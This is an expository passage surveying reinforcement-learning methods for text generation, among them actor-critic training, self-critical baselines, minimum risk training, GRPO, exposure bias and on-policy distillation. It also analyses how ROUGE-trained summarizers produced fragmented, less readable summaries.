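Bahdanau and colleagues tried to give each word its own feedback. They trained a second network, the critic, to predict the score that the finished text would get if the policy chose a given next word and then carried on sampling. The policy is called the actor. With Q(a) for the critic's prediction for word a, the gradient at one position is

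Σ Q(a) ∇p(a)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. An update can therefore raise a promising word that the policy did not sample, whereas REINFORCE gets information only about the sampled one.

Unlike the actor, the critic also receives the reference translation. This is possible because the critic is needed only during training. To give the critic more frequent feedback, the program scores the unfinished translation after every word and uses the change in score as that word's reward.

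The critic's predictions are less noisy than the scores of single samples, but they can be systematically wrong, and the actor then learns from the errors. The two networks also train on each other's output. Bahdanau and colleagues trained the critic on its own before letting the actor learn from it, and used slowly updated copies of both networks to keep training stable. Training failed altogether when the critic's copy was not updated slowly. The critic also sometimes gave very high values to words that the actor almost never chose, so the researchers added a penalty that pulled the critic's predictions towards their mean.

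They compared four ways of training the same German-English system:

| Training | BLEU, greedy decoding | BLEU, beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 19.33 | 21.46 |
| REINFORCE with a linear baseline | 20.92 | 21.35 |
| REINFORCE with the critic as baseline | 22.24 | 22.58 |
| Actor-critic | 21.66 | 22.45 |

The best result came from using the critic only as a baseline, where its errors cannot bias the gradient. Beam search shrank all the gains and left REINFORCE with the linear baseline slightly below cross-entropy. On a much larger English-French dataset, actor-critic training combined with cross-entropy did better than using the critic as a baseline. With beam search, however, it beat cross-entropy alone by only 0.4 points (31.13 against 30.71).

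Bahdanau and colleagues noticed that the actor tended to put almost all its probability on one word. The gradient then vanishes because the actor no longer samples other words. Adding some cross-entropy training helped, but they considered the problem unsolved.

### Monte Carlo rollouts

Liu and colleagues estimated the value of each word by sampling instead of training a critic. After each word of a sampled caption, they used the policy to finish the caption several times and averaged the scores. These completions are called Monte Carlo rollouts.

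Suppose the completions that follow "a bus" average 0.80, and those that follow "a bus parked" average 0.75. The word "parked" then gets an advantage of −0.05, even if the original caption scored 0.875. The estimate is noisy with only a few rollouts, but it has no systematic error because it uses actual scores of texts that the policy wrote. Liu and colleagues used a small learned model only to supply the baseline.

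Training with rollouts took about twice as long as training with cross-entropy, but it was more stable than MIXER. When Liu and colleagues used each method to maximize a weighted mix of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE, rollouts reached 1.013 on CIDEr-D. MIXER reached 0.924 with its original optimizer, below the 0.947 of cross-entropy. With a better optimizer and careful tuning, it reached 0.991. Repeated runs with rollouts gave similar results.

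### The self-critical baseline

Rennie and colleagues simplified the baseline instead. For each photograph, the program samples one caption and produces another by greedy decoding. The score of the greedy caption is the baseline:

advantage = r(sampled caption) − r(greedy caption)

Self-critical sequence training compares the score of a sampled caption with a baseline, the score of the model's greedy caption for the same photograph. If the sampled caption scores 0.5 and the greedy one 0.4, the sampled words become more probable. The method needs no learned estimate of the reward, and the baseline adjusts to each photograph, so an ordinary caption of an easy photograph is not reinforced just because it scores high. The baseline is valid because the greedy caption does not depend on the sample. It also matches training to how the system is used, since a sample is reinforced only if it scores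 higher than the caption the system would currently produce.

Like REINFORCE, the method gives every word of a caption the same advantage. Rennie and colleagues tried a version with a separate baseline for each word and found no significant further gain on COCO. The simpler version scored slightly higher than MIXER on CIDEr (106.3 against 104.9, with scores multiplied by 100) and became the standard way to train captioning systems.

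The score of a single greedy caption is still an imperfect estimate of the policy's average score. Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, sampled five captions for each photograph and compared each one's score with the average of the other four. This made the gradient less noisy and raised CIDEr by 0.8 to 3.0 points on all four networks tested. When the baseline was only one other sample, CIDEr was lower than with the greedy caption. Researchers now also train language models with this leave-one-out baseline, called RLOO, as in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026).

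### Minimum risk training

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, reversed the sign of the same objective and minimized the expected loss, or risk. The loss is usually the negative of a smoothed BLEU score for one sentence. In their illustration, three candidate translations have losses of −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has a risk of −0.50. Shifting the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 lowers the risk to −0.83.

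Since no program can list all translations, theirs samples 100, removes duplicates and adds the reference. It then treats this small set as if it contained every possible translation, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1:

Q(y) = p(y)^α / Σ p(y′)^α

where the sum runs over the set and α controls how strongly Q favours the more probable translations. Within the set, the program can calculate the risk exactly. Its gradient is

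α × E_Q[(loss(y) − average loss) × ∇log p(y)]

where E_Q and the average loss both use the weights Q. The average loss of the set thus works as a baseline, with no need for a critic or a greedy translation. Because the reference is in the set and has the best possible score, every update also makes the human translation more probable, or at least never less so, relative to the rest of the set. In this respect the method keeps some of the effect of cross-entropy training.

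The results depended heavily on α. A value of 0.005 worked best on the Chinese-English validation set, while 0.1 lowered BLEU sharply. At 0.005 the weights are almost equal, so a translation a thousand times as probable as another gets only about 1.035 times its weight. Training therefore minimizes something quite different from the policy's true expected loss. Choshen and colleagues later analysed this discrepancy formally.

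Minimum risk training gained up to 7.2 BLEU points over cross-entropy on Chinese-English test sets, 1.4 on English-French and 1.6 on English-German. Shen and colleagues suggested that the Chinese gains were larger partly because that data had four references per sentence instead of one. They also asked two people to compare 100 pairs of Chinese-English translations without knowing which system had produced each one. One person preferred minimum risk training in 54 percent of cases and cross-entropy in 22 percent. The other preferred them in 53 and 25 percent, respectively. The sample is small, but it shows that training on BLEU could also produce translations that readers preferred.

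Training on a metric is not always the best way to improve it. When Shen and colleagues compared training metrics, the system trained on Translation Edit Rate had a worse edit rate on the validation set (53.83) than the system trained on BLEU (53.48, where lower is better). Its BLEU score of 30.14 was also slightly below the 30.48 from cross-entropy training. They thought the cause might be that training scored single sentences while the evaluation pooled the whole set.

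### Group averages in language models

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *SPS* (2026) describes as one of the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithms for language models. Like Luo's method, GRPO samples several responses to the same input and uses their average reward as the baseline, so it doesn't need a critic about as large as the language model. It also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, limits the size of each update and penalizes drift from an earlier copy of the model. Because of the division, a group of two responses scoring 0.5 and 0.3 gets advantages of +1 and −1, but so does a group scoring 0.401 and 0.399, even if that difference reflects little about their quality. *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning* (Liang, 2025) applied GRPO to the older task of maximizing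 CIDEr and reported a score of 100.0, compared with 97.6 for self-critical training and 84.3 for cross-entropy.

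## Exposure bias and the case for reinforcement learning

The methods described so far all train a network on texts that it samples itself. One reason was exposure bias. In cross-entropy training, the words before each prediction, called the prefix, come from a human text, but in use they come from the network itself, so early errors may compound.

The case for metric rewards combines three claims: that training and generation are mismatched, that the mismatch makes the output noticeably worse, and that metric rewards are the cure. The first is true by construction, and the second is an empirical question. Even if the second is true, the cure may be to train on the network's own texts, which does not require BLEU or ROUGE as a reward.

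### How errors can compound

The standard argument comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's decisions, such as a driver's steering. Cross-entropy training fits this description if the expert is a human writer and each decision is the choice of the next word.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a task of T steps. In situations that the expert gets into, the program makes a mistake with average probability ε. If mistakes had no after-effects, it would make Tε of them. But a mistake at any of the T steps might put the program in unfamiliar situations, where it could get all the remaining steps wrong. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most

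T × ε × T = T²ε

At an error rate of 1 percent, that is 4 mistakes in a 20-word sentence instead of 0.2. In some problems, mistakes do grow quadratically when the error rate is small. Ross and colleagues quote a formula for one such problem that gives about 1.9 mistakes in 20 steps and 6.4 in 40.

The bound assumes that the program may never recover from a mistake. If it can recover, as a writer usually can after choosing an odd word, errors grow more slowly. Suppose a mistake adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards, and ε is the error rate in situations the program itself gets into. The extra cost is then at most uTε, which grows only in proportion to the length T if u stays constant.

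The quadratic bound also does not account for the fact that cross-entropy training fits the distribution of whole texts, including their prefixes. It does so because the log-probabilities of the words add up to the log-probability of the whole text. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that the loss in quality then need not grow with length. Their proof assumes that the network can represent the expert exactly and uses the same parameters at every step, and that the total reward stays within a fixed range.

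Real networks cannot represent human writing exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that, in the worst case, cross-entropy training then picks a network whose error, relative to the best available network's, grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. The same limit applies to any objective that adds up a separate loss for each word, even if the network trains on its own texts.

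Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The program acts, an expert says what the program should have done in each situation it encountered, and the program retrains on all the answers collected so far. For text, a person would have to supply the next word for huge numbers of machine-written fragments. Ranzato and colleagues considered it generally intractable to compute the best next word after such a fragment.

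### Scheduled sampling

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, avoided the need for an expert by reusing the human text. Before each prediction, their training program randomly chooses whether to give the network the previous word from the human text or the network's own previous word. The network always receives the human's word at first, then receives its own increasingly often as training continues. The target is always the next word of the human text. Ranzato and colleagues called this method Data as Demonstrator in the comparison with MIXER described earlier.

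They also pointed out that it can teach the network to repeat words. If the human text is "I took a long walk" and the network has produced "I took a walk", the network learns to write "walk" again, because "walk" is the fifth word of the human text.

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed with two-word texts that this flaw is systematic. Suppose half of all texts are "good morning" and half are "thank you". When training feeds the network its own first word, the target still comes from a human text that may have begun differently. After the network's own "good", the target is "morning" half the time and "you" half the time. If training uses the network's word in a random half of cases, the best prediction after "good" is 75 percent "morning" and 25 percent "you". If it always uses the network's word, the best prediction ignores the first word. Scheduled sampling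 is therefore inconsistent, meaning that even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network, it does not recover the true distribution of texts.

It nevertheless worked for captions, and Bengio and colleagues used it in the entry that won the 2015 COCO contest. On 5,000 development images, their single networks scored as follows:

| Words the network sees in training | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
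| Human words only (cross-entropy) | 28.8 | 89.5 |
| Human words, increasingly replaced by its own | 30.6 | 92.1 |
| Human words, increasingly replaced by random ones | 29.2 | 90.9 |
| Its own words only | 11.2 | 49.7 |

Huszár guessed that the method succeeded because training stopped before it converged on the wrong answer. Part of the benefit may instead come from regularization, meaning any disturbance that keeps a network from memorizing its training data. The random words do not resemble the network's own mistakes, yet they produced more than half of the CIDEr gain, though less than a quarter of the BLEU gain.

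Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, argued that exposure bias is a failure to generalize to unseen texts, and that many of the proposed fixes are forms of regularization. He trained networks on a million sentences from books and measured the average loss per sentence. A plain language model had a loss of 47.65 on its training data and 53.01 on new sentences. Scheduled sampling that replaced 1 percent of the human words raised the training loss to 48.08 and lowered the loss on new sentences to 52.90, as one would expect from mild regularization.

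Schmidt also tested reward augmented maximum likelihood, which trains on human texts with some words changed, favouring changes that keep a reward high. It uses none of the network's own words. Its loss on new sentences was 52.86, compared with 52.87 in the same setting for Schmidt's own method, which added the network's predictions. But this loss measures predictions after human-written prefixes, so it cannot show whether a method improves the texts a network writes by itself.

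### How much harm the mismatch does

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, measured the harm from exposure bias by varying the source of the prefix. They trained a language model on Wikipedia articles and gave it the first 20 words of an article, followed by 20 to 60 more words from either the article or the model itself. The model then wrote another 20 words. If errors compound, the model should do much better after human words, and the difference should grow with the length of the prefix.

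The difference was tiny. BLEU after human prefixes was between 0.998 and 1.003 times the BLEU after the model's own, with no clear trend. On a scale from 0 to 5, human raters gave average quality scores of 3.74 and 3.72 with 20-word prefixes and 3.61 and 3.59 with 60-word ones. Ratings of how well the continuation fitted the prefix differed by about 3 percent, partly because the model's prefixes were worse.

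The test could detect damage to the prefix. Shuffling the words of the human prefix lowered BLEU by about 6 to 9 percent, but the loss shrank as the model kept writing. He and colleagues called this self-recovery and suggested that it stops errors from accumulating. They acknowledged that their measures do not assess general quality, since a model that ignored all previous words would pass the test.

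Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion using texts of up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words). They tested GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, and used a copy fine-tuned on Wikipedia as a stand-in for the expert. At each position they measured how far GPT-2's predictions were from the copy's. They then compared the total error when GPT-2 continued its own text with the total it would have made on expert-written prefixes. The accumulated error grew almost with the square of the length. The excess depended on how GPT-2 chose its words:

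| Decoding | Excess error | Repeated four-token runs |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search (5 candidates) | 70% | 0.81 |
| Greedy | 61% | 0.90 |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 39% | 0.19 |
| Sampling, temperature 1.2 | 25% | 0.16 |

Human text scored 0.03 on the same measure of repetition. Arora and colleagues argued that error accumulation explains the repetitive text, because changing the decoding method does not change the model's accuracy on human prefixes. This also means a different decoding method can remove much of the problem without any change to training.

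The figures may overstate exposure bias for two reasons. The version of GPT-2 tested was not fine-tuned on Wikipedia, so the human prefixes did not represent its training text. The fine-tuned copy may also estimate poorly what should follow a repetitive passage, since it was also trained on human text. Still, the 39 percent excess with plain sampling contradicts the near-zero effect He and colleagues found with the same kind of decoding. Length could explain part of the difference, because their prefixes were at most about 100 words.

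In translation, the source sentence guides every word, which should limit the damage from exposure bias. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, studied cases where that guidance is weak. They trained German-English systems on medical texts and tested them on other subjects, including law, film subtitles and the Koran. Two bilingual annotators counted hallucinations, which are translations that are at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. For "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him"), the system trained with cross-entropy wrote "Do not pass it."

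On medical texts, the training domain, only 1 to 2 percent of translations were hallucinations. On the other subjects, minimum risk training reduced hallucinations from 35 to 29 percent in one pair of systems and from 33 to 26 percent in another. In the second pair, BLEU rose from 11.2 to 12.0 on the unfamiliar subjects but stayed about the same on medical texts (58.9 and 58.8), so a test set from the training domain would have shown no benefit.

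Wang and Sennrich also compared the probabilities that the cross-entropy system gave to correct translations and to random medical sentences of the same length. The correct translation was clearly more probable only for the first few words. After that, the next word of either sentence was about equally probable, so the system's probabilities did not steer it back to the correct translation after a bad start. Minimum risk training widened the gap between the probabilities of correct and random sentences. Hallucinations also became more common as beam search considered more candidates. Minimum risk training reduced this increase in the second pair of systems, but not in the first.

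This is good evidence that relying too much on the prefix does harm under unfamiliar conditions. It doesn't show which part of minimum risk training helped, because the system learned from both its own sampled translations and their BLEU scores. Wang and Sennrich had no comparison system that trained on its own samples without BLEU.

### Training on own texts without a metric

Methods differ in who writes the prefix and in what the network learns from:

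| Method | Author of the prefix | Training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Human | Next human word |
| Scheduled sampling | Human and network | Next human word |
| Reinforcement learning on a metric | Network | Score of the whole text |
| DAgger | Mostly the network | Expert's choice at each step |
| On-policy distillation | Network | Teacher model's probability for each word |

On-policy distillation trains one language model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, on texts that the student writes. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) places it in the same line of work as DAgger, scheduled sampling and the experiments of Ranzato and colleagues. The version in Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* works like this:

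1. The student samples a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher computes the probability of each word in the response, given the words before it.
3. The training program gives each word the advantage log p(teacher) − log p(student) and updates the student by policy gradient.

Suppose the student has written "I took a walk" and adds a second "walk". The student gave this word a probability of 0.2, and the teacher gave it 0.001. The advantage is ln(0.001/0.2), or about −5.3, so training makes the second "walk" much less probable, whereas scheduled sampling would have made it more probable. The teacher serves as DAgger's expert, and it can score any prefix the student produces.

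The procedure minimizes the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much less probable the student's texts are under the teacher than under the student. Huszár had proposed this divergence in 2015 as the ideal objective for natural-looking text, with human writing in the teacher's place, but he considered it impractical because nobody can calculate how probable an arbitrary text is among human texts. With a teacher model, the corresponding probability can be calculated. As *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains, the gradient has the form of a policy gradient that rewards texts that have high probability under the teacher. The method therefore still uses reinforcement learning techniques but needs no reference text or BLEU score.

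Thinking Machines Lab cites results for Qwen3, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. All three versions in the table began with training on teacher-written answers. AIME'24 is a set of competition mathematics problems.

| Training | AIME'24 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher-written answers only | 55.0% | not reported |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
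| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning at a tenth of the cost. One likely reason is that the teacher gives feedback on every word, while reinforcement learning gives one score for the whole answer.

A further experiment by Thinking Machines Lab comes closer to isolating the effect of training on the student's own texts. A student that had trained on 400,000 teacher-written answers solved 60 percent of the problems. On-policy distillation raised this to 70 percent with about 77,000 further prompts. The lab extrapolated that reaching 70 percent with teacher-written answers alone would have taken about 2 million prompts in total. The two kinds of training also used different teachers and different losses, which may account for some of the difference.

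Exposure bias may matter more in distillation than it did for He and colleagues, because a small student often cannot represent its teacher. Rohatgi and colleagues found that errors grow in this case. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) reports such growth in a student model that handles images and text. The gap between the student's accumulated error on its own prefixes and on reference prefixes widened as responses got longer.

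Exposure bias can also be reduced without sampling from the student. The method in *DistillLens* (2026) does so while training on fixed teacher-written texts, according to a measure based on that of Arora and colleagues. Methods that did sample from the student scored higher on ROUGE-L but usually trained more slowly. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) also reduces exposure bias without student samples, by mixing two kinds of training target.

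A network can therefore learn from its own mistakes without a metric, so exposure bias is not a reason to prefer BLEU or ROUGE as the reward. The case for using either metric depends on the other argument made in 2015, that training should use the same measure as the final test.

A teacher's word-by-word judgments can also miss a wrong answer. In one example from Thinking Machines Lab, the student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as arithmetic and overlooked that they would melt. The teacher gave low probabilities to the words that began the faulty reasoning, but not to the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the earlier text. A reward for the whole response would have penalized the wrong answer. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues write in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* that it is unclear when the teacher's signal helps and when it does harm.

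Training can also combine the two kinds of feedback. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes training software that can use the teacher's signal alone or with GRPO and a task reward. In a first experiment with the teacher's signal alone, the student learned to reason more briefly, as its teacher did, without losing performance.

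## Summaries trained on ROUGE

*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) tested whether training a summarizer on ROUGE, the same measure used to evaluate it, produces better summaries. The ROUGE scores rose, but human raters found the summaries much harder to read.

### The CNN/Daily Mail experiment

Paulus and colleagues used the CNN/Daily Mail dataset, which pairs online news articles with bullet-point summaries written by people. They trained on about 287,000 examples, with articles of about 630 words and summaries of about 50. Their system was abstractive, meaning it wrote its own sentences, whereas an extractive system only selects passages from the article.

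They first trained the network with cross-entropy, then continued training it with either ROUGE-L alone or a mixture of ROUGE-L and cross-entropy. Both versions used the self-critical update, with the ROUGE-L score of the greedy summary as the baseline.

The human evaluation used 100 randomly chosen test articles. Five crowd workers scored each summary from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it is) and relevance (how well it captures the important parts of the article), without knowing which system had produced it.

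| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture of both | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE-L alone raised all three ROUGE scores but lowered readability by 2.58 points. Relevance also fell, perhaps partly because garbled sentences convey little. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues, 2019) later analysed these ratings and found a rank correlation of 0.77 between readability and relevance. ROUGE-L's correlations were only 0.13 with readability and 0.18 with relevance.

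The paper's abstract reports a ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 and more readable summaries, but these results come from different systems. Of the three systems, the one that scored 41.16 produced the least readable summaries.

For an article about the racing driver Jenson Button, the system trained only on ROUGE-L produced a less readable summary than the cross-entropy system but scored higher on ROUGE-1, 50.00 against 41.58. The cross-entropy summary has faults, including the two-word sentence "The Briton", but most of its sentences are complete. The ROUGE-L summary opens with two good sentences about Button missing his 100th race for McLaren, then breaks into pieces such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." It ends with "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ."

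Paulus and colleagues found that this system's most common readability problem was short, truncated sentences towards the end of its summaries. None of the three systems could write the same three-word sequence twice, but that restriction does not prevent fragments.

### Why fragments raise ROUGE

Paulus and colleagues reported ROUGE as an F-score that gives recall and precision equal weight. This can be written as

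F = 2M / (c + r)

where M is the number of matches, c is the length of the summary and r is the length of the reference. If a system adds k words and m of them are new matches, the score rises whenever

m / k > F / 2

Adding words to a summary with a ROUGE-L score of 0.39 raises the score if more than about one in five of them matches the reference. Words such as "in" and "and" are so common that adding another may well produce a match. A complete sentence usually needs some words that the reference lacks, so it can score lower than a fragment made of likely words.

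ROUGE-L depends on word order, but only within a sentence. The sentence "After the vote on the budget the minister resigned" has the same nine words as the earlier reference, "The minister resigned after the vote on the budget." Their longest common subsequence is six words, so the sentence scores 0.67. Adding a full stop after "budget" raises the score to 1 because ROUGE-L then matches the two pieces separately, even though the first is a fragment.

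The training method adds to the problem because every word of a sampled summary gets the same advantage. When a good opening earns a high score, training also reinforces the fragments that follow it. Scialom and colleagues saw this pattern in their system trained on ROUGE-L, whose summaries often began reasonably and became meaningless as they grew longer.

Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward. The summaries then almost always reached the maximum length and often broke off mid-sentence. The same inequality may explain why. ROUGE-2 scores were only about 0.15, so extra text raises the score if just one in thirteen of the added word pairs matches the reference.

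### The mixed loss

Paulus and colleagues expected that ROUGE alone might not produce readable text. Cross-entropy training teaches a network which words are likely to follow one another in human summaries, so they combined the two losses:

L_mixed = γ × L_RL + (1 − γ) × L_CE

L_CE is the cross-entropy loss on the reference, and L_RL is the self-critical loss. They set γ to 0.9984.

Paulus and colleagues describe γ as a factor that accounts for the different sizes of the two losses, so a value of 0.9984 does not mean that ROUGE had 99.84 percent of the influence. In the cross-entropy loss, the log-probability of each word counts in full. The self-critical loss multiplies it by the difference in ROUGE-L between the sampled and greedy summaries, which may be only a few hundredths. With a difference of 0.03, the factor for each word is 0.9984 × 0.03, or about 0.03, compared with 0.0016 for cross-entropy.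 The factor in the ROUGE term is then about 19 times as large, although the ratio of the two loss weights is 624.

Even this figure overstates the influence of ROUGE over many updates. Some samples score above the greedy summary and others below it, so their effects partly cancel, while the cross-entropy term always pushes the model towards human text. The balance also depends on the scale of the scores, since measuring ROUGE from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1 would give it a hundred times as much weight for the same γ.

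The system trained with the mixed loss was rated highest of the three for both readability (7.04) and relevance (7.45). Its gains over cross-entropy were only about 0.3 points each, and Paulus and colleagues gave no margins of error. A later study with the same number of articles and raters had margins of nearly 0.2 points on each average, so such a test can barely detect gains of this size. The improvement over training on ROUGE alone was much larger and is not in doubt.

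The mixed loss seems to have limited the optimization without solving the problem. It leaves the reward unchanged, so fragments can still raise ROUGE, but it makes them less probable because human summaries rarely contain them. The system gained only 1.41 points on ROUGE-L, about two fifths of the gain from training on ROUGE-L alone. Its summary of the Button article has complete sentences, but one of them makes little sense: "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain."

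Scialom and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the problem remained. They also used a mixed loss, with a different network, and their system trained on ROUGE-L received a readability score of 2.14. Each row below gives the change from the same network trained with cross-entropy:

| System | ROUGE-L | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| Paulus and colleagues, mixed loss | +1.41 | +0.28 |
| Paulus and colleagues, ROUGE-L only | +3.59 | −2.58 |
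| Scialom and colleagues, ROUGE-L with mixed loss | +4.16 | −4.93 |

Readability fell most in the systems whose reward scores rose most. Three systems from two studies with different raters cannot establish a general rule, and neither study reports ratings for the ROUGE reward at several values of γ. But the result of 2.14 shows that adding cross-entropy does not guarantee readable summaries.

### Rewards for salient words and entailment

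*Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (Pasunuru and Bansal, 2018) changed the reward to address two weaknesses of ROUGE, which gives every word the same weight and does not measure whether statements are true.

Their first reward, ROUGESal, gives more weight to salient words, those that carry important information. A classifier learned to recognize these words from a reading-comprehension dataset in which people had marked the answers to questions. The second reward uses another classifier to estimate the probability that the reference entails each sentence of the summary, meaning that the sentence follows logically from the reference, and averages the results.

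Very short sentences received misleadingly high entailment scores. Pasunuru and Bansal therefore multiplied the reward by the ratio of the summary's length to the reference's. This removes the incentive to write too little, but the ratio exceeds 1 when the summary is longer than the reference, so it can also reward extra length.

Their program alternated between the two rewards from batch to batch, so they didn't have to choose a weight for each, and it used a mixed loss throughout. ROUGE-L was 36.07 with cross-entropy, 36.66 with ordinary ROUGE-L as the reward, and 37.10 with the two new rewards.

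Crowd workers compared 100 of the new system's summaries with those of the pointer-generator, which See, Liu and Manning had trained with cross-entropy in 2017. They preferred the new system by 55 to 34 for relevance and by 54 to 33 for readability, and saw no difference in the rest. But the workers did not compare it with Pasunuru and Bansal's own system trained on ordinary ROUGE, so the result does not show that the new rewards were better than ordinary ROUGE. Pasunuru and Bansal also measured the improvement in entailment, from 28.2 to 29.0 percent, with the kind of score that training had rewarded.

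Comparing summaries with the reference also penalizes true statements from the article that the reference does not support. Pasunuru and Bansal tried comparing summaries with the whole article instead, but this worked less well, probably because the classifier had not been trained on such long texts.

Training on ROUGE may improve accuracy in a narrow subject without an entailment reward. *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary* (2019) reports that training on ROUGE substantially improved the factual correctness of radiology summaries. Radiology reports contain a limited range of facts, so matching more of the reference's words may often mean reporting more of the same findings.

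### Rewards from question answering

Scialom and colleagues rewarded summaries for containing the answers to questions about the article. Their program hides a name in a sentence from the article, and a question-answering network looks for the missing name in the summary. One score measures how closely the network's answers match the correct ones, and the other measures the probability it gives the correct answers. Neither score needs a reference summary. Scialom and colleagues argued that the scores also reflect readability to some extent, because the network learned to find answers in ordinary prose.

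They combined both scores with ROUGE-L, using either equal weights or weights fitted to the human ratings from Paulus and colleagues. The fitted weights were 0.86 for ROUGE-L, 2.27 for the probability of the correct answer and 0.64 for the match between answers. Three English speakers then rated summaries of 50 articles:

| Reward | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy only) | 37.44 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
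| ROUGE-L | 41.60 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| ROUGE-L and question answering, equal weights | 38.33 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| ROUGE-L and question answering, fitted weights | 37.94 | 6.96 | 6.21 |

With fitted weights, relevance improved and readability stayed close to its original level. Training on more articles, without reference summaries, raised relevance to 6.80, but these articles came from the test set used to evaluate the system.

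The comparison with ROUGE-L has a flaw. Scialom and colleagues set γ to 0.5 for the question-answering rewards, which makes the weight of cross-entropy relative to the reward 624 times as large as at 0.9984, the value Paulus and colleagues used. Scialom and colleagues took the lower γ as a sign that they did not need cross-entropy to keep summaries readable, but it gives cross-entropy more weight, which implies the opposite. They do not state γ for the ROUGE-L system. If they used 0.9984 there, the stronger cross-entropy term in the question-answering systems could explain much of the difference in readability.

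The two question-answering systems both used a γ of 0.5, so they are easier to compare. Readers rated the one that gave ROUGE-L a larger share of the reward a full point less readable. Yet both scored 136.4 on the metric whose weights were fitted to human ratings, so even that metric did not reflect the difference.

### A reward for novelty

Abstractive systems often copy long passages from the article. Kryściński, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization*, therefore rewarded n-grams that do not occur there:

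novelty = (new n-grams / all distinct n-grams in the summary) × (summary length / reference length)

"Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization" used a reward of 0.9 × ROUGE-L + 0.1 × novelty, with novelty measured on three-word sequences. It used the mixed loss with the same γ of 0.9984, and again included the length ratio to stop the system from earning a high reward with a very short summary.

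On the validation set, adding novelty to the ROUGE-L reward raised the share of new three-word sequences from 24.2 to 39.9 percent, while ROUGE-L barely changed (38.13 and 38.06). The final system also included a separate language model to help with phrasing. Five people rated 100 of its summaries, which scored 6.35 for readability and 6.63 for relevance, compared with 6.76 and 6.73 for the pointer-generator. The margins of error were just under 0.2 points, so the system's summaries were probably somewhat less readable than the pointer-generator's and about equally relevant.

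A good paraphrase and a mistake can both raise the novelty score, since both can contain phrases absent from the article. Kryściński and colleagues showed this with a baseline that inserted random words into the summaries of a cross-entropy system. Inserting a word with a probability of only 0.0005 after each existing word raised the share of new three-word sequences from 25.4 to 26.5 percent. Training on ROUGE discourages random words to some extent, but ROUGE does not measure whether a new statement is true.

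### Reinforcement learning for choosing sentences

Chen and Bansal (2018), in *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting*, kept ROUGE as the reward but changed what reinforcement learning controls. Their system has two networks:

1. The extractor chooses sentences from the article.
2. The abstractor rewrites each chosen sentence in a shorter form.

They first trained both the extractor and the rewriter with cross-entropy, then used reinforcement learning only on the extractor. For each sentence the extractor chooses, the reward is the ROUGE-L score of the rewritten sentence against the corresponding reference sentence, or zero if there is no corresponding sentence. The extractor can also choose to stop, and the reward for stopping is the ROUGE-1 score of the whole summary.

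The extractor can choose only complete sentences, and the reward does not change how the abstractor writes. Reinforcement learning therefore cannot teach the system to add "In" or "And" to gain a match. It still raised ROUGE-L from 36.04 to 37.59, and a further step that removes repetition raised it to 38.54.

In 300 comparisons, crowd workers preferred the new system to the pointer-generator by 137 to 120 for relevance and by 133 to 128 for readability, with the rest ties. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The results are consistent with the claim that the method preserves fluency, but the evaluation did not include the same system without reinforcement learning.

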